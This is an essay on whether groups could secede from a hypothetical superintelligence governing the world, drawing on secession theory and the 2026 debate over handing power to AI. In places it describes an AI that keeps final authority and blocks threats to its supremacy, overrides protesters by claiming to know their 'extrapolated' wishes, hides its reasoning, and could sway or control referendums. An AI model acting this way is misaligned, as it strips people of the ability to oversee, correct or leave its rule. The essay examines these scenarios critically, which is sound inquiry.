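# The Right to Secede from an AI-Governed World Order

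## What does it mean to secede from an AI that governs the world?

A group secedes when it withdraws from a political authority and takes the territory it lives on with it. Norway seceded from Sweden in 1905, and the Baltic republics seceded from the Soviet Union in 1991. According to Wellman, in *The morality of secession*, moral philosophers wrote almost nothing about the subject before the 1990s, when the Soviet Union broke up and Allen Buchanan's 1991 book *Secession* did much to fill the gap. Philosophers have since developed several rival accounts of when a group may leave a state and take land with it.

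Those accounts are about states run by humans. Suppose instead that a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, held final political authority everywhere and no rival power could resist it. The world would then live under an AI-governed order ("the order"), which could take any of several proposed forms. Some of its subjects might want to leave even if the AI governed well, and it is not obvious whether they would have a right to.

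Hardly anyone has written directly about seceding from an AI that governs the world. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, finds no established literature even on a limited governing role for a superintelligence. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), requires a withdrawing state to spend twelve months helping inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. But that clause covers states leaving a treaty with other states, not people leaving the rule of an AI. The application of secession theory to AI is therefore mostly new reasoning from established theories. Claims about the AI-governed order that name no author are extensions of this kind and should not be attributed to Buchanan, Wellman or the other theorists.

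### Leaving with the land

Buchanan defines the right to secede as a group's right to act together for independence from the existing state, and independence includes taking territory. Territory distinguishes secession from emigration. Tomasi's *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation* summarises Buchanan as saying that emigrants move beyond the boundaries of a state's authority, while secessionists stay where they are and redraw the boundaries to fall outside them. Secessionists therefore dispute the state's authority over territory, whereas emigrants dispute only its control over who may leave.

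Revolutionaries want to overthrow the government or remake it for everybody, while secessionists can leave it in place, with all its powers over the people who remain. Secessionists need not think it a bad government for those people.

A region that governs itself within a state has not seceded, however much power it has. It may run its own schools, police and taxes, but the central government keeps final authority. Likewise, if the AI-governed order gave a region nearly every power of government, the region would still not have seceded, because the order would keep the authority to take those powers back.

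A personal opt-out is narrower still. A patient might refuse the treatment that the order recommends, or a defendant might ask for a human judge. Each avoids a particular decision but remains subject to the order's authority, including its authority to decide which opt-outs exist.

States have also broken up in other ways, most of which would have no counterpart under the order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Secession* lists secession to join a neighbouring state, partition by outside powers, agreed dissolution (Czechoslovakia) and expulsion (Singapore, from Malaysia). A world under a single authority has no neighbouring states or outside powers, though the order could still expel a region against its will. Buchanan calls it "hole-of-the-donut" secession when the remaining state completely surrounds the departing territory, which is unusual today. Under a worldwide order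 this would be the normal case, at least for small groups, because the seas and airspace would belong to the order too.

### What kind of right

Secession is consensual when the existing authority agrees to it or a constitutional procedure allows it, and unilateral when neither is true. Norway's departure was consensual because it followed from a negotiated agreement with Sweden. A region can start the process on its own and still leave by consent. In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada applied "unilateral" to the final act of leaving without prior negotiation, not to the first step. Philosophers focus on unilateral secession because it is more disputed and more likely to end in large-scale violence.

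A group has permission to secede if it does nothing wrong by seceding. It has a claim-right only if others also have a duty not to interfere. A group can therefore have the permission without the claim-right. The International Court of Justice treated the two legal questions separately when it considered Kosovo's 2008 declaration of independence from Serbia. According to the *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 22 July 2010* (2010), the Court understood its task as deciding whether international law prohibited the declaration, not whether Kosovo was entitled to make it. The Court observed that an act may break no law without being the exercise of a right.

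This distinction matters more under the order than among states. A group with only a permission to leave a state may still fight and win, but no group could defeat the order. Permission is therefore worth little unless the order holds back, and the question becomes whether it has a duty to do so. Because nobody could leave in defiance of the order, "unilateral" secession could at most mean leaving without its agreement while it fulfilled a duty to stand aside.

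The remaining distinction is between absolute and pro tanto rights. An absolute right binds others whatever the consequences, while a pro tanto right holds unless stronger considerations defeat it. In the Quebec case, the Canadian court held that a clear vote for independence would create a duty to negotiate, because none of the rights involved was absolute. It rejected both the view that the rest of the country would have to accept secession and bargain only over logistics, and the view that it would have no obligation at all. The ruling concerned constitutional law, but the same structure applies to moral rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses an absolute moral right to secede as implausible, since others would have to permit secession even if that meant war, and reads the main theorists as defending pro tanto rights. Even a pro tanto right puts the burden of argument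 on whoever would refuse the group. The theorists therefore disagree about who has a pro tanto claim-right to secede unilaterally.

### Remedial theory and choice theory

Remedial theory models secession on revolution, holding that a group may secede unilaterally only as a last resort against serious injustice. On this view, a sufficiently just state has rightful jurisdiction over everyone in its territory, including those who would rather be elsewhere, and forfeits it only by committing grave wrongs. Buchanan, the view's best-known defender, counts only a few kinds of wrong as sufficient. The restriction applies only to unilateral secession, so a remedial theorist can still favour negotiated separation or wide self-government within the state for groups that have suffered no injustice.

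*Choice Theories of Secession* (Speetzen and Wellman, 2016) describes choice theory, or plebiscitary theory, as the view that some groups may secede at their own discretion, whether or not they have ever been victims of injustice. In the version that matters here, a majority in a territory may secede if both the new government and the one left behind would be viable, meaning able to do what a legitimate government must do. Unlike nationalist theories, which hold that the right to secede belongs to nations, choice theory does not require the group to share a language or a culture.

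Both are moral theories, and existing law is stricter than either. As Wellman notes in *A Theory of Secession* (2005), international law applies a "saltwater" test that limits the right to secede to overseas colonies, so even most groups with a remedial case don't qualify.

### What changes when the governor is a superintelligence

Remedial and choice theorists would both accept a government's massacre of its subjects as grounds for secession. But an AI-governed order may never do such a thing, or even err by ordinary standards. Remedial theory would then seem to give nobody a case for secession, unless rule by an AI is itself a wrong. Rost gives two reasons to think it might be. The first, from the philosopher David Estlund, is that producing better outcomes does not by itself confer a right to rule. The second is domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere with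 you at will, whether or not it does. Even a benevolent superintelligence can dominate people.

Rost also questions whether people could verify the governor's record. They would need an independent measure of its performance, and judging whether that measure captured what they cared about might require abilities they lacked. So "it never errs" could be true without anyone being able to know it. Rost expressly sets world government aside and analyses a much milder case, an AI with a limited mandate that human institutions must periodically renew and may suspend or dissolve. Applying the argument to the order is therefore an inference, but it seems fairly safe because the order lacks these safeguards, whose strength Rost already doubts.

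The next difference is power. The order is a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control how territory is allocated, so it controls secession. This is true even if it is neither oppressive nor conspicuous. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that enforces a few background conditions and goes almost unnoticed in daily life, with a great variety of independent communities beneath it. The definition also makes it hard to say what would count as secession. According to Bostrom, a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed within reach of Earth. By the same reasoning, if a region became independent, the order would no longer hold final authority everywhere. But if the order could take the region back at any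 time, the region may not really have left.

No territory would lie outside the order. Bostrom points out that when a state decays, some of its people may emigrate, other states may intervene, and the example of more successful societies may encourage reform. None of this would happen under a bad singleton, although a good one might deliberately keep a diversity of societies within itself to reduce the danger. The Supreme Court of Canada expected foreign governments deciding whether to recognise an independent Quebec to consider how each side had behaved in the negotiations. Under the order, no third party would exist to make that assessment, so the authority that people want to leave would also judge whether they had left properly.

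Finally, the order may act on what people would want instead of what they say. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A honours his decision but does not help him. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should be guided by humanity's extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought better and were more like the people they wish to be. Counting votes would not reveal this volition because, in his example, a strong and settled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%.

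A state that refuses to honour a referendum has to argue that the vote was unclear or that other interests outweigh it. An AI order guided by extrapolated volition could instead claim that the voters themselves would have chosen to stay if they had been better informed. Secessionists would find this argument unfamiliar. Yudkowsky saw the danger of humans making such claims, and thought nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow a person's volition while that person protests. He also wanted the extrapolation to be much readier to veto an action than to command one. But that preference doesn't settle whether to allow secession, because either refusing or granting exit can look like the cautious choice.

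### Three parties who ask to leave

The theories are easier to compare in an imagined case where three parties ask to leave an AI-governed world order. The order governs 8 billion people and, by ordinary standards, governs them well. It keeps the peace, its courts are fair, and nobody goes hungry.

The valley is a region of 200,000 people, 70% of whom want independence. It has never been a country and has no complaint of mistreatment. Only one in 40,000 people under the order lives there, so its departure would barely affect everyone else unless it then did something dangerous. It has a promising claim under choice theory if it meets the viability condition, but under remedial theory it has a claim only if being ruled by an AI is a wrong. Its 140,000 supporters of independence would take 60,000 opponents out of the order against their will, and those opponents could then complain, as the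 majority does now, of living under an authority they had not chosen.

The former state has 5 million people and had its own government until the order absorbed it without a vote. The nearest precedent is the Baltic republics, whose independence in 1991 many regard as the recovery of territory that the Soviet Union had wrongly annexed. Buchanan describes secession in such cases as "the reappropriation, by the legitimate owner, of stolen property", and Tomasi considers this perhaps the most powerful argument for a right to secede, because it directly establishes a valid claim to the land. It is harder to say whether the argument still holds when the absorption did the inhabitants no material harm, and perhaps a great deal of good.

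A single objector might want the order's authority to end at their garden fence. Strictly speaking, this is not secession, because only groups secede, and Buchanan calls people who make such claims "individual independents". He treats "Everyman's yard his country" as an absurd outcome that a properly limited right to secede would never lead to. Tomasi disagrees, arguing that a seceding group might simply be many individuals who each have a right to leave and have decided to use it together, just as people marry without a group right to marriage.

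## What kinds of AI government have been proposed?

Whether the valley, the former state or the single objector could leave would depend partly on the kind of AI government they lived under. Writers have proposed or imagined several kinds since 2004. Most of these writers explain how humanity as a whole might avoid or reverse a bad outcome, but few discuss what a minority could do if everyone else were content.

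### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal remains one of the most detailed, although he called his essay obsolete in the text itself. A superintelligence would first model individual human minds in as much detail as it needed. It would then estimate their extrapolated volitions, assuming that they had "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky added this condition because people form their views by dealing with one another, so the AI should not extrapolate each person in isolation. Finally, it would act only where it found coherence, meaning strong agreement among many extrapolated wishes without strong opposition.

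The estimates could go wrong in several ways. A person's extrapolated wish might be unpredictable, which Yudkowsky calls "spread", or contradict itself, which he calls "muddle". It might also be at a great "distance" from what the person wants today, meaning that they would find it incomprehensible, whereas they would readily agree to a closer wish once somebody explained it. If spread and muddle were too great, the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

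An AI of this kind might not govern for long. Yudkowsky describes it as an "initial dynamic" that would work out what humanity would want in its place, which might be another superintelligence, a legislative procedure or a constitution. He expected people to want emergency help and a few background rules while they grew wiser, then direct voting once their decisions no longer clashed with their deeper wishes. The proposal is therefore closer to a method for choosing a government than to a finished government. Until the choice was made, though, the AI would have the kind of power that defines an AI-governed world order.

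Yudkowsky considered two main safeguards. The first was a "last judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who might look at the predicted outcome before the launch and answer yes or no. The judge and the programmers could stop the project but not edit the result: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Yudkowsky was unsure whether the project would need a judge, and he thought a judge could easily get the answer wrong. He expected even a good future to contain something that would horrify people today, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800. This safeguard ends at the launch, after which the programmers have no special role.

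The other safeguard still applies afterwards. If people's extrapolated volitions rejected the arrangement, the AI would replace itself with something they preferred or shut down in an orderly way. An actual protest would have some influence, because present wishes feed into the extrapolation. But the AI could override the protesters if it predicted that they would later be horrified at getting their way.

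Neither safeguard lets an individual or a group leave. The last judge would decide for all of humanity, and a shutdown would end the arrangement for everyone, including those who liked it. Yudkowsky considered an AI that followed each person's volition separately, but rejected it as a starting point. He argued that a collective process could later decide to split into individual ones, but individual processes could not rewrite the rules governing how they interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. Somebody would also have to decide in advance who counts as an individual and how to treat infants.

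Christian Rovner, one of Yudkowsky's correspondents, objected that a minority might want power only over itself. Yudkowsky replied that granting this would mean choosing libertarianism on behalf of all humanity. He conceded that his design is wrong if libertarianism is correct, and that an extrapolated 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He still refused to write in a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong, but he guessed that humanity would add a bill of rights to whatever came next.

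The 140,000 people in the valley who want independence are less than 0.002% of the order's population, too few to produce coherence by themselves. They could leave only if the extrapolated wishes of the rest of humanity favored letting them go, or at least did not strongly oppose it. This might well happen, and Yudkowsky thought individual volition could make sense as the final arrangement. But the exit would depend on everyone else's goodwill, and the valley would have no claim-right to leave if that goodwill were missing. It might not even learn why it had been refused, because Yudkowsky thought the AI would harm people by arguing with them or showing its reasoning, although he held that nobody need change their opinions to match its conclusions.

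### The singleton and the benevolent dictator

Bostrom's singleton is a much broader idea. Coherent extrapolated volition would probably create one, at least at first, but a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would also be one. The concept therefore doesn't specify what dissenters may do. Even a singleton that let people choose among the societies within it could withdraw that choice.

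*Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, describes a dozen possible outcomes of superintelligence without recommending them all. In his "benevolent dictator" scenario, one superintelligence runs the world and most people are glad that it does. It has ended poverty and disease, and has divided the Earth into sectors for different ways of life, including religious, traditional and hedonistic ones. Each sector has local rules, but the AI also uses constant surveillance to enforce rules that apply everywhere, such as bans on harming others, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence.

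People can move to another sector whenever they like, which Yudkowsky's text doesn't guarantee. But they remain under the same world order wherever they move, so this isn't secession. Making the valley its own sector would give it only regional self-government. Tegmark imagines that some people would want more freedom to shape their society but would keep quiet because challenging the machine would be suicidal.

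### The case for handover

In late 2026 a public argument broke out over handover, the deliberate transfer of final decision-making power from humans to AI. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had defended the idea in October in *Against Against Handover*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Alexander distinguishes handover from "successionism", the view that AI should replace humans as rulers even if this harms human interests. Under "handoverism", which Alexander finds plausible, people would continue to put their own interests first, but might serve them best by giving control to aligned AIs, meaning AIs that reliably want what people want them to want.

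Alexander describes several forms of AI rule, the fifth of which is "God". Parekh lists five visions: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". If these names carry their usual meanings, dissenters would fare very differently under them. Political philosophers use "night watchman" for a minimal state that only protects people from force and fraud, so such an AI might leave communities almost entirely alone. Voters can normally remove a president. "Kemalist" suggests the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Atatürk's secular republic and overthrew elected governments that it thought had strayed. A guardian AI might likewise allow a good deal of self-government but not let a region leave. These are inferences from the names, not Alexander's own terms.

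Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reads Alexander as favouring "God", in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". The request makes no exception for people who would rather arrange their own part of the world. A benevolent AI might let them leave, but the decision would belong to the AI, which could later reverse it.

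In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) recommends giving AIs most high-stakes decisions once they are aligned, coherent and well tested, and says their values should change as they reflect. This creates a problem about consent, because a person might accept the AIs' values at the handover but reject the values they had reached thirty years later. If that person had no way to leave, their original agreement would bind them to principles that nobody could have told them about when they agreed.

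In July, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a more cautious plan written as a scenario. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. AI Futures estimates that it would have come in 2030 without the agreement. The plan aims to prevent human extinction and to stop a tiny group from controlling the world's only superintelligences.

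Teslo calls this scenario the most concrete account of handover. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the decade before superintelligence is spent solving alignment, spreading power widely and "keeping the whole thing reversible". This reversibility protects governments that want to turn back before superintelligence exists. People who wanted to leave an AI government afterwards would need a different provision, which the plan's introduction doesn't include.

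### Objections from consent and self-determination

Teslo would object even if the AI ruled well. She grants that people might live in comfort, but in a civilisation "whose direction is no longer ours to decide". She cannot see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also doubts that anyone could be sure enough of the AI's benevolence to justify the risk.

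A worldwide referendum might answer her point about consent for the majority, but if 90% of the order's 8 billion people voted for handover, the other 800 million would come under AI rule without having agreed to it. The vote would not answer her point about self-determination either, since people can vote to give up control of their future, and their children will then grow up without that control.

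According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies supports some version of handover, and that support is higher among people in core roles inside the companies. Teslo made this rough personal estimate after a few weeks of conversations in San Francisco. Some of these supporters are more resigned than enthusiastic. One lab employee told her that handover was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other option once superintelligence existed.

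Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, considers this resignation typical of the industry. *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which he adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October, presents his own views, not the company's. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people in the industry accept AI rule because they share an intuition that it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. Ball thinks it is neither inevitable nor good. He argues that if believers had known five or ten years ago what today's AI could do, they would have predicted far more unemployment and loss of human power than has occurred.

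This is good evidence that they misjudged the pace, but weaker evidence about the eventual outcome. Ball admits that he could be wrong. He said that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, many basic tenets of liberalism might have to go.

How AI comes to govern matters for secession. If people deliberately hand it power, those with doubts can make terms for leaving a condition of their agreement. But if AI gains power gradually, because companies and governments that rely on it outcompete the rest, there may never be a point at which anyone could ask for such terms.

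### The dispute over Anthropic

The argument reached a wider public on 25 November, when the news site Axios reported on Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited people familiar with internal discussions who described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. These employees reportedly reasoned that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. This argument is open to Estlund's objection that good results alone confer no right to rule.

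Mills also quoted an old company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and past remarks by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei denied the same day that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. Axios stood by its report.

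Outside readers disagreed about the denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with Amodei's other public statements and doubted that the 2023 slide had gone through full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders made it reasonable to infer that he supports handover. The public evidence about some employees' views seems stronger than the evidence about Amodei's own.

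Under Amodei's stated position, dissenters would have a vote, but a small group could be outvoted every time. He spoke of self-determination, as secessionists do, but he was comparing AI rule with autocracy, not discussing whether a region may leave.

### Is there a stable alternative?

Rival executives also opposed handing control to AI. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If such limits held, an AI-governed world order would never come about, and nobody would need to secede from it.

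Mowshowitz doubts that the critics have a workable plan. He thinks every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligence, is either worse than handover or too unstable to last. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, in which humans would stay in control by using monitoring and aligned AIs to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. This would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz describes handover as deeply unwanted and would like somebody to come up with a better plan.

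His argument is a serious challenge to anyone who wants superintelligence without handover, but it does less to show that handover must include everyone. People who gave power to an AI because they saw no stable alternative could still set aside territory for those who refused, as long as the refusers did not bring back the instability by building a rival superintelligence. None of the main participants appears to have proposed this. They have argued mostly about what humanity should choose and paid little attention to what the outvoted could do afterwards.

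### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who rules | Can people revoke the rule? | What may dissenters do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition | An AI guided by humanity's extrapolated wishes, until it installs a successor | Before launch, by an off switch; afterwards, only if extrapolated volitions reject it | Keep their opinions; the text has no exit for individuals or groups |
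| Bostrom's singleton | Any single top-level agency, human or AI | Depends on its form | Depends on its form |
| Tegmark's benevolent dictator | One superintelligence | No | Move to another sector, still under the AI |
| Alexander's "God" | A godlike AI that people have judged to be aligned | The request to the AI includes no means of revoking it | The request includes no exit |
| AI Futures' *AI 2040* | Governments and companies until superintelligence arrives in 2040 | Reversible before superintelligence | The introduction gives no exit terms |

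## What wrongs would justify leaving?

None of the published plans for AI rule lets an outvoted minority leave, so any right to do so would have to come from a moral argument. The most cautious such argument is remedial theory, and Allen Buchanan's version lists the wrongs that would justify leaving.

### How a government loses its claim to land

On Buchanan's theory, a government may control territory because it provides justice to the people who live there. Because its claim rests on justice, people cannot cancel it by preferring another government. The government loses its claim only if it fails to provide justice, and the failure must be serious and persistent, since every government commits some injustices. Even then, secession must be the last resort. If a court ruling, a change of policy or self-government within the state would end the wrong, the group should accept that instead.

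A grievance alone does not explain why the victims should get the land. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways they might have a claim to it. They may be taking back territory that was already theirs, or they may acquire a new claim because independence is the only protection they have left.

Buchanan names three kinds of wrong that can justify unilateral secession:

- genocide or other large-scale violations of basic human rights
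- unjust annexation
- persistent violation of an agreement that gives a group limited self-government within the state, as when Slobodan Milošević destroyed Kosovo's autonomy in 1989

A stricter remedial theorist would accept only the human rights violations. The three-part list omits the most common complaint, "discriminatory redistribution", meaning taxes or economic policies that favour other regions without a moral justification. Buchanan observed in *Federalism, Secession, and the Morality of Inclusion* (1995) that virtually all secessionists accuse the state of it. Under the list, unfair taxes would presumably justify leaving only if they violated basic rights.

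In 2021 Buchanan considered whether a group might also gain a right to secede if it had a reasonable claim to self-government and the state refused to negotiate about it. This suggestion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports from a personal communication, doesn't include a test of what makes a claim reasonable.

### Rights violations and broken promises

By ordinary standards, the order in the imagined case violates no basic rights. If it began to imprison thousands of its critics, they would have a ground for leaving, but they might still struggle to show that secession was the last resort. Independence may be the only way to stop a human government from persecuting a minority, whereas a superintelligence might correct an injustice within hours of hearing about it. The better the order was at correcting its mistakes, the fewer groups could pass Buchanan's test.

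The victims of a malevolent order would have a claim-right to leave but no way to use it. The remedial right would therefore be most useful against an order good enough to admit a wrong, such as having annexed a country decades earlier.

Whether the order could break a self-government agreement depends on how it came to power. Suppose a region accepted the order's rule in return for a written guarantee that the region's parliament would control schools, policing and land use. One emergency override would not be a persistent violation. But if the order overruled the parliament every year, the region would have grounds to secede, even if each of the order's decisions was wiser than the parliament's, because the wrong is breaking the agreement.

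An AI that gained power gradually might never have promised anything, so a region could not cite a broken promise as a ground for leaving. It seems odd that a ruler should be safer from secession because it never bargained with its subjects. Buchanan's 2021 suggestion would partly fix this, since the order's refusal to discuss terms would itself give a region a ground for leaving.

### Did the order annex the former state?

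The former state has the strongest case under Buchanan's theory. Even if the order absorbed it peacefully, that would not settle the matter. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational to the World Order* explains that the ban on annexation concerns who holds title to territory, which is a separate issue from the regulation of war. *A Theory of Annexation* (2025) looks instead at how a state controls a territory: whether it regards the land as its own, absorbs the local administration into its bureaucracy and erases the symbolic differences between itself and the territory. An order that replaced the former state's ministries with its own systems and retired the state's flag would fit this description, although the paper is about states, not AI.

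The former state's government might have agreed to the absorption. The Atlantic Council's *All West Bank annexation proposals are illegal* distinguishes annexation from cession, in which territory changes hands by mutual agreement. Suppose the cabinet signed a treaty giving the order final authority without consulting the people.

Immanuel Kant would have rejected such a treaty. Miller's *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination* recounts that Kant objected to European monarchs bequeathing their realms to one another. He held that nobody may acquire an independent state "by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift", because a state is a society of people and only that society may dispose of itself. On this view, the people might be able to give their country away, but their rulers could not do it for them. An elected cabinet has a better claim to act for the people than a monarch had, but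 voters choose a cabinet to govern for a limited term, and this treaty would end their power to choose another. The treaty looks valid only if the cabinet had asked voters for a mandate to sign it and won.

The order might try to repair the omission by holding a referendum afterwards. Russia's military occupation, aggressive propaganda and hasty timetable discredited Crimea's 2014 referendum. In *Secession and Annexation*, Catala (2015) asks whether a vote more like Scotland's that year would have made secession more defensible. Even a vote that looked just like Scotland's could be suspect in the former state, because the order could out-argue any human campaign and would also control the count. The result would be credible only if the order stayed out of the campaign and people could check that it had.

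Defenders of the order could ask why the absorption matters if people now live under a just government. Miller raises a similar objection to followers of Kant such as Jeremy Waldron and Anna Stilz, and it applies to Buchanan too. If a state has a right to its territory because it provides justice there, then a state that annexes its neighbour and grants everyone full rights seems to gain a right to the neighbour's land.

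Buchanan (2002) argues in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* that a legitimate government must not be a usurper, meaning that it must not have gained power by wrongly deposing a legitimate government. Governing well would not be enough for the order to meet this condition. But the condition protects only legitimate governments. If the former state had been a dictatorship that tortured its citizens, the order would not have deposed a legitimate government, and the annexation would probably not justify secession.

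Miller doubts that Kant's followers can explain the wrong of annexation by justice alone. He argues that Kant's ban on annexation makes sense because Kant thought of each state as the home of a people with its own character. That view is close to the nationalism that Kant's followers want to avoid. Buchanan would not welcome Miller's conclusion either, since he denies that nations as such have a right to secede.

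### How long does the grievance last?

Any remedial theorist who accepts annexation as a ground for secession has to decide how long ago the annexation can have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "moral statute of limitations" problem and treats it as unsolved. The Soviet Union annexed the Baltic republics in 1940 and they left in 1991, so 51 years is apparently not too long. But many people there could still remember independence, and many Western governments had never recognised the annexation. A state absorbed into a world order would have no foreign governments to support its claim.

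Under Kant's theory, as Miller reconstructs it, how a state acquired its boundaries does not matter morally if the state is legitimate now. An annexed state would then lose its claim as soon as the world order began to govern it justly, and annexation would hardly ever justify secession from a good government. At the other extreme, if claims never expired, borders almost everywhere would be open to dispute, because armies have taken so much of the world's land at some time.

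One reason to let old claims lapse is that the victims have died and later generations have built their lives under the new arrangement. A superintelligence might weaken this reason by greatly extending human life. Eighty years after the absorption, millions of the people it wronged could still be there to complain, alongside millions who had been born or moved there since. The order could also easily exploit a fixed time limit, because an AI that does not age could wait for it to expire. It might be fairer to ask whether people had kept asserting their claim and had ever had a proper chance to press it.

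### Is having no vote a human rights violation?

Even people whose countries joined willingly could not vote the order out, a complaint they would share with the former state. Article 21 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to take part in the government of their country, and makes the will of the people, expressed in periodic and genuine elections, the basis of a government's authority. Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) gives every citizen the right to take part in public affairs and to vote in genuine periodic elections.

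The order would fall short of both standards, although their drafters had states in mind. It might allow local elections, but the winners would hold only the powers it left them. A single worldwide referendum on the handover would not be enough either, because both articles call for periodic elections.

It is less clear that the missing vote violates a *basic* human right, as Buchanan's list requires. The Covenant allows states to suspend the right to vote (Article 25) in a public emergency, but never the bans on torture and slavery, so it apparently gives the vote less protection. Buchanan also treats the vote separately from the most basic rights. He accepts that where the institutions for elections do not exist, for example after a state has collapsed, an unelected government can be legitimate if it protects basic rights by acceptable means and is not a usurper. He could hardly accept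 this if the vote were one of those basic rights.

But Buchanan also holds that where people can authorise a government democratically, only a democratic government is legitimate. Many people under the order had elections before the handover and could presumably hold them again. He argues that if people are equals, somebody has to explain why only some of them make and enforce the laws. Good laws do not explain this, however fairly they treat people, but democracy partly does, because everyone has an equal say in choosing who makes and enforces them.

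Buchanan thinks a say in the basic laws is part of treating people with equal concern and respect. A defender of the order might reply that the inequality disappears under an AI, because no human rules another and everyone equally lacks a say. This reply is weak because excluding everyone would not show them respect.

The order's results are a bigger problem for Buchanan. He must assume either that democracy can protect everyone's basic interests, so that people lose nothing by insisting on it, or that an equal say matters so much that people should have it even if another system would protect them better. He relies on the first assumption and admits that the second is harder to defend. In 2002 he could fairly say that democracy's opponents had not shown it to be incompatible with equal protection for all. But suppose a superintelligence prevented millions of deaths a year that elected governments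 had failed to prevent. Democracy might still protect people adequately, but choosing it would lead to more deaths, so Buchanan would need the second assumption.

Even if the missing vote made the order illegitimate, a right to secede would not automatically follow. All 8 billion people would have the same grievance, so if that grievance were enough, any region able to govern itself could claim a right to leave, and remedial theory would permit almost as many secessions as choice theory. The last-resort condition also favours reform over exit, so people should first ask the order to submit to elections.

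Giving voters the power to remove the AI would end its final authority, and with it the AI-governed order for everyone. Letting the objectors leave might be a smaller change. This is perhaps the best argument for treating the lack of such a vote as a ground for secession, but it goes well beyond Buchanan's list.

### Immunity as a reward for justice

Remedial theorists say their rule gives governments good incentives. A just state is immune from unilateral secession and can expect international support in keeping its territory, while a persecuting state risks losing land. In his 1995 essay, Buchanan contrasted this with a rule that any unit of a federation may leave after a majority vote. Under that rule, centralised states would refuse to create federal units, or would restrict migration to stop a minority from becoming a local majority. Separatists would have a reason to gather in one region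 and drive other people out. In Kansas before the American Civil War, the prospect of a plebiscite on slavery led each side to try to expel the other by force.

These incentives would mostly disappear under the order. Nobody could take territory from it, and there would be no other states to reward or punish it, so it would act justly only if its own values led it to. Part of Buchanan's worry about federal units would remain, because an order that wanted to keep the world united might deny self-government to places like the valley if it expected them to vote for independence later.

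Immunity from secession would also be harder on dissenters under a world government. Someone who dislikes a just state can sometimes move to another, but if the only government in the world were immune, nobody could live under a different one without its permission.

### Objections from Seymour and Moore

Seymour (2007), in *Secession as a Remedial Right*, agrees with Buchanan that unilateral secession requires a prior wrong, but thinks Buchanan's list of such wrongs is too short. He argues that every nation has a right to internal self-determination, meaning a right to develop and to determine its political status within a larger state. A state that denies this right commits a wrong that can justify leaving.

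Seymour relies partly on the United Nations' 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations, which protects the territorial integrity of states that respect self-determination and have a government representing the whole people, without distinction of race, creed or colour. Seymour infers that a state that fails to meet these conditions may lose this protection. This reading is plausible but not certain, because a rule that protects states that meet the conditions does not strictly imply that groups may secede from states that do not.

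Seymour also applies Buchanan's own tests to Buchanan's list of just causes. These tests require a principle of secession to fit the progressive parts of international law, stand a realistic chance of acceptance, avoid perverse incentives and make moral sense in very different societies. Seymour argues that the list is more conservative than the 1970 Declaration, and that peoples who feel wronged but find no lawful remedy may turn to violence. He would leave the list open because just causes may arise that nobody has yet considered. Rule by a superintelligence is an obvious candidate, since Buchanan drew up his list with human governments in mind.

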